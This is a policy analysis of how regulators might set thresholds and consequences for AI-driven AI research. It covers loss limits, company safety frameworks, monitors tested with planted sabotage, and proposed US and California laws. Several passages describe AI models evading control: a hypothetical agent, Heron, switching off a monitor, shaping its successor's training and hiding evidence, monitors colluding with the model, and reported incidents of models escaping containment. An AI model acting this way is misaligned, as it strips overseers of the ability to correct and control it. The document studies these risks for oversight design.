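The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three equally likely tokens each time. The natural logarithm of its perplexity is 1.15, which researchers call the log-perplexity or the loss. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2, for a perplexity of 2.19 and a loss of 0.79.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code held out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the mathematics model, and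 OpenAI expects the further abilities at about 2.0.

These differences look small, and a regulator can't tell from the numbers alone what a model at 0.70 could do. The scale is useful mainly because a company can measure a base model before training it to act as an agent. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

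### A sevenfold acceleration

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take OpenAI 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

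To set a limit at 0.70, a regulator would need to know which rate to expect, but the cause of the acceleration is disputed. A commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited all at once from new chips and two years of accumulated research. On this account, the acceleration came mostly from people's work and the fast rate won't last. gw offers this as a default hypothesis, not an established fact.

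The measurement could also be misleading. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact. thezvi doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

Broader measures of capability don't show the same sudden break. METR researchers have suggested that this mismatch could arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note.

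### Altman and Brockman's proposal, and Kaplan's reply

On November 30, eight days after Pachocki's post, Sam Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman proposed using such measurements to set limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, companies would agree on a series of limits and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure.

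In Pachocki's version of the limits, as Kaplan describes it, a company would promise not to cross a capability limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. For example, companies might agree that no company should go below a loss of 0.70 until its monitors caught 95 percent of planted sabotage. A company at 0.72 whose monitors caught 88 percent would have to improve them before going below 0.70.

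Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve and several objections. The most important is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable while hardly changing its loss. Faisal gives the figures, which use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
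| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. It would also have missed the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3. According to Epoch AI, the best scores on the public version of the index rose by about 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived, so if the two versions use similar units, that gain represents about a year and a half of progress. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

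A loss limit would also give companies a reason to pretrain smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also look for better training methods while they waited, then move faster once they had met the milestone.

Finally, Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses aren't comparable, because each company uses its own text and its own units. Loss per token, for example, depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 12-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 4.6. If one divides the passage into four tokens and the other into three, their losses per token are 1.15 and 1.53, but both have a loss per character of 0.38. Companies could fairly easily agree to report loss per character, but they would still need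 a common text that none of them had trained on.

Kaplan supports publishing loss figures but would base limits on three other measurements: a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The two partly agree, since Pachocki's limits would also use measurements besides loss. Kaplan thinks loss gives a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. One sensible compromise would therefore be to require more safeguards whenever loss is very low, but never to exempt a company from the other tests because its loss is high.

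### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written thresholds for AI research into their safety frameworks. The wording quoted here comes from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026.

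| Company | Threshold | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Automated R&D, by ability | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost |
| Anthropic | Automated R&D, by speed | "Double the rate of progress" in overall AI capability, plausibly owing in large part to automated research |
| OpenAI | High | Impact "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 |
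| OpenAI | Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Acceleration | AI use has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Automation | At roughly comparable cost, a model can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to make AI better |

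The thresholds based on ability differ greatly in how early a model would reach them. OpenAI's High threshold requires only that a model be a good assistant to each researcher, while Anthropic's requires that it be able to replace all of them. If Anthropic's researchers cost $1 billion a year, a model that could do all their work for $5 billion would qualify. By then the company could already run its research without people, so this condition comes too late to be a warning. Google DeepMind's wording is ambiguous because "any team" could mean a single team or every team, and a model might reach the first level years before the second.

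A regulator that relied on the speed condition in OpenAI's Critical threshold would also act late. At five times the 2024 speed, a company would make 20 months of 2024-pace progress in the four months it might take to confirm that the speed was sustained.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model hadn't reached High, based on coding and research tests that included the debugging problems from OpenAI's own history. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't reached its research thresholds, based on tests such as RE-Bench. Both results are more than a year old and predate the strongest models of 2026. OpenAI's agents now do several workdays of work for every human workday, but that ratio doesn't measure whether they work as well as a mid-career engineer, so we can't tell from it whether a model has reached High.

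Better tests might settle where to set the threshold, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. To test whether a model can do a month of research, for example, a regulator needs tasks that take a person a month, and people to attempt the same tasks for comparison.

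### Whether Anthropic has doubled its speed

Anthropic said in August that it hadn't reached a doubling, based on estimates of how much faster its models were improving and a judgment of how much AI had contributed. METR's later estimate of roughly double is too uncertain to settle the question. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain.

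Anthropic's definition is demanding in some ways. It requires AI to make two years of ordinary progress in one year, which is much more than a doubling of researchers' output. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, together they produce a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

The speed also has to be double "the fastest rate of extended progress" that Anthropic has seen without a significant contribution from AI, over at least three generations of models. Whether this condition is met may depend on which company's progress counts. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running comment thread, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and agents were too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in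 late 2025 and is now only somewhat faster than OpenAI's was after its speedup. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning, but later.

Anthropic may have crossed the threshold if it compares its speed only with its own past, but it is probably far from crossing it if OpenAI's 2024 acceleration also counts as progress "we've observed". A regulator copying this threshold would have to specify which companies' past progress counts.

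The rule on causes is easier to meet, because Anthropic only has to show that AI is a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling. nostalgebraist's explanation would therefore keep the rule from being met only if it made a substantial contribution from AI implausible. This is a sensible way to treat uncertainty in a warning threshold, since a company could otherwise put off declaring it crossed for years by arguing about causes.

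A doubling still wouldn't show that an intelligence explosion had begun. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats Anthropic's speed-up as moderate evidence that one is more likely. Training compute didn't grow faster during the speed-up, which counts against the extreme view that more research labour is almost useless without more chips. But chips could still cap the acceleration at several times today's speed. A measured doubling would therefore give a regulator good reason to look harder for such limits instead of assuming there are none.

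### How companies arrange the work

The automated share of a company's work may barely change while AI takes over the one line of research that builds the next model. A threshold could instead depend on what a particular model is doing and what it has access to. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology looks for ways to tell routine AI development from true RSI and asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

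Heron shows why the configuration matters. In one configuration, it speeds up code for AI chips on isolated computers, and an engineer tests every change. In another, it writes the rewards for its successor's training, can merge its own changes and helps to choose the safety tests. The model, its test scores and the number of tasks it does could be the same in both, but only the second lets it shape its successor and hide the evidence.

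A regulator might require stronger safeguards when an AI agent's work feeds into a more capable model, the agent can change training or tests without approval, and nobody independent checks the result. These three conditions would separate most cases that need stronger safeguards from those that don't. Inspectors could check the agent's permissions in access logs, and the threshold would apply when the company granted those permissions, before any harm occurred.

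Anthropic already has a threshold of roughly this kind. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting consequences. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where models might manipulate how their successors are trained or the evidence about their safety. A model doesn't have to be better than human researchers to meet this threshold, so it can do so long before it meets either of Anthropic's thresholds for automated R&D.

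Companies could still game a threshold based on configuration. They might give one agent permission to write the training code and another permission to merge it, so that neither had both. The rule would have to treat cooperating agents as one system. It would also have to define "independent" clearly, since a second copy of Heron shouldn't count as an independent check on the first.

### Approval and understanding

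Some proposed red lines depend on whether people still approve each change. A statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing says, "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". An inspector can easily check that someone approved a change, but a company can keep supplying approvals after the approvers no longer understand what they are approving.

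Reviewers' understanding is a better basis for a threshold, if someone tests it with planted flaws or comprehension audits. A regulator could require more safeguards once reviewers missed, say, 20 percent of planted flaws. The test has to include enough flaws to estimate the miss rate reliably. If reviewers miss 10 of 50 flaws, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 33 percent. If they miss 100 of 500, the range narrows to about 17 to 24 percent.

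This threshold is a better measure of the risk of losing control than of the risk of rapid acceleration. A company's staff might understand every experiment even as progress became five times as fast, or they might lose track of research that was hardly speeding up.

### Why many researchers distrust red lines

Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger asked 25 AI researchers about such limits for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They held the interviews, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They had invited 182 people, found through published papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations. Seven of the participants worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

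Twenty of the 25 participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Their most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify other dangers. In 17 interviews, participants worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. But participants disagreed about whether governments should set red lines, which the study defines as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments when crossed.

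Many participants thought a precise limit would measure the wrong thing. As a forecasting researcher put it, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. One participant mentioned an AI that could do 40 hours of work by itself, a milestone that seemed a long way off in 2025. At the pace METR has measured, AI would have reached it by about October 2026, when people still set the research priorities at both Anthropic and OpenAI. A red line there would have required a big response to a milestone that was less decisive than it had sounded.

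Others doubted that anyone could enforce the limits. A researcher at a frontier company thought verification would be "a nightmare", and some participants thought it would require unjustifiable surveillance. Limits would also be hard to time, because they could block useful research if set too early and would achieve nothing if set too late. Still, a former frontier researcher who called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor" also called them the most trustworthy, because a fixed rule, though crude, is hard to argue with.

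Almost all the participants favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to rigid limits, often without being asked. They suggested compulsory reports on the automation of AI research and more visibility into internal models. This would let governments respond to what they learned instead of committing to a guess about where to set a limit. But a government could receive every report and keep deciding that the evidence wasn't yet strong enough to act.

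The study can't show how common these opinions are. Most of the people invited didn't take part, the sample wasn't random, and one researcher developed the categories alone. The interviews also took place before the rapid automation of 2026. They are more useful as a list of objections that anyone setting a threshold has to answer, and those objections still apply.

### Six quarters at one company

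Suppose Heron's developer gives a regulator the following figures. The developer has ten lines of research, and the one that post-trains its next model becomes AI-led in the third quarter. All the numbers and trip points are invented.

| Measure | Trip point | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Trips in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, in units of 10^25 operations | Over 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 12 | Q6 |
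| Pretraining loss | 0.70 or less | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 | Q6 |
| Research task that AI completes half the time, in hours | 100 | 20 | 32 | 52 | 85 | 137 | 222 | Q5 |
| Share of all research work that AI leads | 50% | 8% | 20% | 34% | 45% | 52% | 57% | Q5 |
| Lines of research that AI leads from start to finish | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Q3 |
| Speed of progress in the quarter, compared with before | 2 times | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 | Q5 |
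| Speed of progress over the past year | 2 times | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.32 | 1.61 | 1.96 | Not yet |
| Planted flaws that reviewers miss | 20% | 9% | 13% | 24% | 31% | 40% | 52% | Q3 |
| New models that no person approved | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not yet |

The company crosses the thresholds for a single line of research and for human understanding in the third quarter. It crosses those for research ability and for the overall share of automated work six months later. By then Heron may have finished post-training its successor, while reviewers missed a quarter or more of planted flaws. The company crosses the compute and loss thresholds only when it starts a bigger training run, and it never crosses the human approval threshold because a director signs for every model.

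The two measures of speed use the same data. A single quarter gives an earlier warning but could reflect one unusually good model. A year's average is more reliable, but at the end of the sixth quarter it is still just under twice the earlier speed, even though progress in that quarter was 2.6 times as fast as before. Anthropic's doubling test would probably be more like the yearly average, because a company needs several models to establish a trend.

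The other company thresholds would be crossed even further apart in time. Heron might already have crossed OpenAI's High threshold before the first quarter, since a model that can often complete 20 hours of research is a capable assistant. If Heron ran the post-training line entirely by itself in the fourth quarter, it would cross Google DeepMind's automation threshold then, provided that threshold is read as requiring the automation of only one team. OpenAI's fivefold speed condition would still be far from met.

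If the developer wanted to avoid regulation, it could keep every training run just below 10^26 operations and rely on reinforcement learning to keep its loss above 0.70. It could also merge the post-training project with one that people direct, so that the report no longer listed a project led by AI, and divide its human work into many small tasks to lower the share that AI leads. Only the measures based on research ability, speed of progress and planted flaws would still work, and only if outsiders chose the tasks and flaws.

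A regulator should therefore combine several thresholds. Compute, revenue or a low loss could determine which companies have to report. A risky configuration or a high rate of missed flaws could then require stronger safeguards. Thresholds for research ability and speed could serve as a backstop in case the company had hidden the earlier signs. Companies would sometimes cross the early thresholds when nothing was wrong, which a government could tolerate if this first led to an inspection, but not if it led to an automatic halt.

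## What crossing a threshold should trigger

An inspection is among the mildest consequences proposed for crossing a threshold, and the most severe is a ban backed by up to 20 years in prison. Intermediate proposals include faster reporting, human approval of each new generation of models, limits on the speed of research and emergency halts. Each of these needs a trigger, an authority that can act, a penalty and a condition for ending the restriction. Without that condition, a temporary restriction can become permanent, and companies have less reason to cooperate.

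California legislators proposed several of these consequences on December 7, 2026. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53, SB 27 would let the state slow AI research, and SB 11 would impose a moratorium (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). The bills may change a good deal, since the legislative session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

| Consequence | Trigger | Who acts | Way back | Penalty |
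|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster reporting (AB 1) | A critical safety incident | The developer, which reports to the government | None needed; the duty is permanent | Up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, which AB 1 would revise |
| Human sign-off (Ginns and colleagues) | A new generation, or an action that is hard to reverse | People at the company, with an outside panel to deal with freezes | A panel member lifts the freeze | The work stays frozen |
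| Speed limit (SB 27) | Progress fast enough to threaten security or control | California's Office of Emergency Services | Quarterly review of the limits | Penalties set in the bill |
| Emergency halt (FRONTIER Act) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | The order lapses after 45 or 90 days unless the Secretary issues another | Up to $10 million a day; up to ten years in prison for wilful violations |
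| Ban on self-improving models (Human Control Over AI Act) | A model that improves itself or changes its own controls | A new federal agency | Federal safeguards exist and the agency approves | Criminal penalties for staff |
| Ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI (Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act) | Passage of the law | A new cabinet-level agency | The pause ends once the agency has working rules and reviews; the ban has no end date | "Corporate death penalty"; up to 20 years in prison |

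### Faster reports

AB 1 would give companies 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. If Heron's developer discovered on March 10 that Heron had been switching off a monitor, the developer would have to report it to California by March 11 under AB 1, instead of March 25 under SB 53.

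The bill would also cover more incidents, including the kind of loss of control that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether even the Hugging Face break-in met the current reporting threshold. Mowshowitz says AB 1 would also treat RSI as a catastrophic risk. A company could no longer leave automated research out of its risk assessments just because it saw no plausible way for that research to cause mass casualties.

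AB 1 would apply its strictest duties to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whereas SB 53 uses revenue above $500 million. The spending test would cover a laboratory that kept its models to itself and sold nothing. Companies above the spending threshold would have to accept evaluators assigned by the state, so they couldn't choose a lenient one.

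Reporting does little harm if the trigger turns out to be wrong, so it suits the earliest and least certain thresholds. But it doesn't stop the research, so a regulator also needs a consequence that interrupts it.

### A person at each generation

Ginns and colleagues would put a person between each generation of models and the next. Their plan, published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, divides the responsibility among several people and monitors:

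- Researchers at the company sort an AI's planned actions into risk tiers before a project starts. Routine work runs at full speed, but changes to the next model's training or tests need a written case and human approval.
- A monitoring model from the same provider checks every action before it happens.
- A second monitor, from a different AI provider, has to approve everything that isn't routine and checks samples of the rest. It reports to an independent outside panel.
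- The panel reports to a government body and can bypass the company's board to do so.

Internal auditors, external auditors and an escalation team add further checks. Any monitoring system can freeze a run immediately, but only a person from the outside panel can lift the freeze. A manager facing a launch date therefore couldn't restart Heron alone.

Ginns and colleagues tested this structure on five hypothetical incidents, each based on behaviour that AI systems had shown in real experiments. They concluded that it would have stopped three of them before they took effect. This kind of test is useful for finding gaps in the design, but it is weaker evidence than a trial with planted flaws, because the designers had to judge how their own monitors and reviewers would respond.

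The second monitor is the hardest part to arrange. Monitors from the same provider may share the research model's blind spots or collude with it, so under the plan another company's model would examine the most sensitive research. Ginns and colleagues acknowledge that the developer would have to agree to this or be legally required to accept it. The developer could run the rival's model on its own computers and send only the verdicts to the panel, but the panel would then need a way to confirm that nobody had tampered with them.

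The panel could also be overworked. Anthropic's published figures imply that its monitors blocked around 20,000 agent actions. If each block had frozen a run, and an outside reviewer had needed 15 minutes to lift each freeze, the reviews would have taken 5,000 hours. A company could reserve freezes for serious cases, but someone would have to decide which cases were serious. An overworked panel might start lifting freezes without reviewing them.

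### Amodei's speed limit

Human approval doesn't set a minimum time between generations, so a company that found faster reviewers could go faster. Amodei's November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* therefore adds speed limits to its proposals for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises the five principles:

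- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or begin using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models. The government can block a release, and also internal training or use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
- Embedded evaluators get roughly the same access as employees.
- A speed limit prevents full RSI.
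- Legislation moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block internal use would cover a model like Heron, which a ban on "deployment" under Anthropic's June framework might not have covered. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period before a significantly more capable model may help improve future ones. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each model. This wait is about as long as the ten business days METR had to query Claude Mythos 5.1, so it allows a limited outside test but not a thorough one.

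A fixed 14-day wait has little effect while progress is slow. If a company takes six months to develop each generation, the wait adds about 8 percent to that time, but if it takes two weeks, the wait doubles it. The limit therefore becomes stricter as research speeds up, even if no official notices the acceleration.

The company in the earlier example takes 12 months over one generation and then half as long over each generation as over the one before, so it could finish any number of generations within 24 months. If the law required a 14-day wait before each new model could start work on the next, the company would finish only three generations in that time, and the fourth about ten days later. The law would then be imposing a minimum generation time like the one Ord studied.

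But 14 days is a very short minimum wait. If the rest of the development process eventually took almost no time, the company could still produce 26 generations a year. A 90-day wait would limit it to about four. Legislators could start with a short wait and lengthen it if generation times fell, which would be easier to justify than imposing 90 days from the start.

The wait also has gaps. Heron could keep working on research while its successor waited, so the company's research would continue. A company could also avoid the wait by making many small updates, none of them "significantly" more capable than the one before, so the rule should compare each update with the last model that completed a full wait. The rule should also define which jobs count as research on future models. For example, a company could call repairing a failed training run maintenance, even though it directly helps to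 build the next model.

Anthropic once accepted a longer delay, postponing training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. It shows that a leading company can pause for about two months, but Amodei warns against relying on self-regulation, because a single company that refused to slow down could put the public at risk.

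### California's limits on computing power

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would let the state slow research by limiting computing power as well as imposing a wait. Democratic state senator Josh Becker introduced it with the support of the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Developers would have to report every month how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Independent evaluators would check the reports.

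The Office of Emergency Services could then cap the computing power used for research, require that a minimum share go to reducing risks, and delay the internal use of new models. Mowshowitz thinks the bill could also lead to absolute limits on how far capabilities advance.

Accounts of the bill differ on what activates these limits. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the cap and the wait as standing requirements, which the office would review every quarter. The same outlet's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) says the office could intervene only after findings that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control. Data Governance Signal also reports that findings would be required, and says the state would have to consider less burdensome options.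 Standing limits would slow research from the start, while limits that depend on findings could come late if companies challenged the evidence.

A cap on the *share* of computing power used for research also becomes weaker as a company buys more chips and its research methods improve. Suppose Heron's developer has 100,000 chips and may use 40 percent of them, or 40,000, for research. If it buys another 100,000 chips the next year, the same cap allows 80,000. If research methods also become three times as efficient, the company can do six times as much research without breaking the limit. To keep research at its original level, the office would have to lower the cap to under 7 percent.

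The cap could also reward growth in other parts of the business, since a company with more chips serving customers could use more for research. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a pseudonymous commentator, thinks AB 1 seems good but has mixed feelings about SB 27, partly because of these fractional caps.

How much a cap would slow progress depends on whether more or better researchers can substitute for large experiments, which is still disputed. If Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate is right, they can't, and limiting the chips for those experiments would slow research almost in proportion. If their higher estimate is right, the company could make up some of the loss with more or better automated researchers, provided it could run them on chips outside the cap. A regulator who doesn't know which estimate is right would do better to combine a cap with a waiting period than to rely on either alone.

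Amodei's fifth principle is even harder to turn into a rule. To limit the pace of the whole industry, governments and companies would have to agree on a measure of capability, whereas a waiting period requires only a date and a definition of research. They are still disputing whether to use perplexity as a measure.

### Stopping a model in an emergency

A speed limit does not help once a dangerous model is already causing harm. AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services issue orders to contain a critical safety incident or disclose information about one. Federal orders under the FRONTIER Act could stop internal use, but only if a catastrophe were imminent.

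It makes more sense to require a report for every incident, and a halt only for those that are still spreading or whose cause the company can't explain, than to require a halt every time. The San Francisco Focal reports that OpenAI acknowledged 79 incidents, besides the Hugging Face break-in, in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks. If each had triggered a week's halt, with no overlap, OpenAI would have stopped for about a year and a half. Halting for every incident would also give companies a strong reason to look less carefully for them.

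Government orders are also slow compared with AI agents. OpenAI once needed about two and a half hours to stop a flagged run, and an official who had to read the report, consult a lawyer and sign an order would take longer. So the company itself has to be able to stop its models immediately. A government order is more useful for keeping them stopped while outsiders find out what happened.

An order to stop Heron should specify whether it also covers a successor that Heron helped build. It should require the company to preserve logs and model weights, because deleting Heron could destroy the evidence of what Heron had changed.

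The proposals differ on what happens when it is unclear whether work is safe to resume. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order lapses unless the Commerce Secretary makes a new finding, so the company can eventually resume. Under Ginns and colleagues' plan, a frozen run stays frozen until someone outside the company agrees to restart it. The second rule seems reasonable for a freeze lasting a few hours. If a halt lasts months, the government should have to keep justifying it, though it will need access to the company's records to do so.

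California has also tried to punish a company after the fact. In November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its models properly during testing. Bonta also accuses the company of failing to disclose the loss of control in time, according to The San Francisco Focal. A court could rule that existing law already requires more care than AI companies have taken, but a lawsuit takes too long to stop a model that is misbehaving.

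### Bans until safeguards exist

Rep. Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would reverse the usual order by prohibiting self-improving models until the government has approved them. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a new agency that would license training and deployment and focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Auditors inside each company would report directly to the agency, which would also set standards for isolated test environments and kill switches for shutting models down. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing models.

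Khanna based the plan on talks with safety nonprofits, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rather than on what AI executives asked for. This reduces the risk that companies will write their own rules, although METR could gain work from a law requiring more auditors.

Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or containment would face criminal penalties under the plan. That would discourage a manager from switching off a monitor to meet a deadline. The law would need an exception for authorised tests with reduced safeguards, but the Hugging Face break-in shows why those tests would have to be securely contained.

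On September 23, 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar unveiled the broadest proposed ban, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Their bill would prohibit superintelligence outright and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had clear rules and a working process for reviewing models. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

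A company that tried to evade the bill would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means the government dissolves the company. Individuals could receive up to 20 years in prison, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The pause can end, but that depends on the government. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, a president who appointed nobody to run the new agency could keep the pause in place indefinitely. Even a government that wanted to end the pause might need a long time, because the FRONTIER Act's first assessments might not arrive until two years after it took effect. A deadline for the agency, followed by a vote in Congress on whether to continue the pause, would limit this risk.

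The bill also defines superintelligence so broadly that prosecutors could argue that some models on sale in 2026 already qualify. A November 2026 Reason article makes this objection in its title, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Reason also reports that Casar called a narrower ban on RSI a priority for the next Congress.

California's version is narrower too. State Sen. Jerry McNerney's bill, apparently SB 11, would temporarily pause the development of technology for recursive self-improvement, according to The San Francisco Focal. This would let companies keep selling models and improving them in other ways, but the state would have to define RSI precisely enough to distinguish it from those other improvements.

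### Matching the consequences to one company

The invented figures for Heron's developer, which cover six quarters, illustrate how a regulator could use these powers in sequence. In the third quarter, AI leads one line of research from start to finish and reviewers miss 24 percent of planted flaws. The regulator sends inspectors and requires an outside reviewer to approve any change Heron makes to its successor's training. The other nine lines of research continue as before.

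In the fourth quarter, reviewers miss 31 percent. Human approval is evidently not working well, so the regulator requires a 90-day wait before the successor may do its own research. In the fifth quarter, the company is progressing more than twice as fast as before, and AI succeeds half the time at research tasks that take over 100 hours. The regulator then also limits the computing power available for automated research.

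The regulator hasn't halted anything yet, because nothing has escaped or caused harm. If Heron switched off a monitor and nobody could explain why, an emergency order would stop Heron and any model it had helped to train. Before the order was lifted, the company might have to bring the share of missed flaws below 20 percent for two quarters in a row, measured on flaws that outsiders chose. Officials and engineers would at least know this requirement in advance.

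This sequence could be too slow if progress became much faster, since each step waits for a quarterly figure. The regulator would then need monthly or even weekly figures and the power to skip steps.

### Competition with China

If American companies slow down, Chinese companies may catch up and build the same dangerous systems with fewer safeguards. This is the main reason Amodei rejects a general halt. In the November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. But Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

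How long the United States can slow down without losing its lead depends on the size of that lead. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and a speed limit halves their pace. If Chinese companies continue at full speed, the lead disappears after a year. If chip restrictions reduce their pace to 80 percent of full speed, the lead lasts 20 months. Amodei wants to gain time by combining limits at home with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and by blocking remote access from China to data centres.

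Amodei also wants better protection of model weights and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another company's model. If followers depend heavily on copying, slower progress at the frontier would leave them less to copy and slow them too, so the calculation above would be too pessimistic. It would be too optimistic if Chinese companies were close to automating their own research, since their pace might then increase.

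Legislators could loosen a speed limit when rivals get close. That would answer part of the objection, but it would give companies a reason to exaggerate how close the rivals are, so the government would need its own estimate.

An agreement would be better than a race under any of these assumptions. Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to pursue international agreements and allied coordination against superintelligence, backed by export controls. Khanna also asks the administration to seek enforceable agreements. Amodei's three-step plan ends with coordination between the United States and China, and he welcomes the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding during an emergency, but it would not require either government to slow anything down.

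Ginns and colleagues point out that a moratorium works only if every leading developer in every major jurisdiction agrees to it and someone can verify compliance. They don't expect such an agreement, so they focus on making RSI safer if it happens. Their argument is much weaker against a waiting period in one country, which could reduce the risk from that country's companies even if no other country adopted it.

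### Checking that companies comply

A waiting period between training a model and using it for research is much easier to check than some other limits. An inspector needs to know when training ended and when the model was first used for research. Access logs record both, and embedded evaluators could confirm the dates with staff. A company might cheat by connecting the model under another name, but it would have to deceive many of its own engineers.

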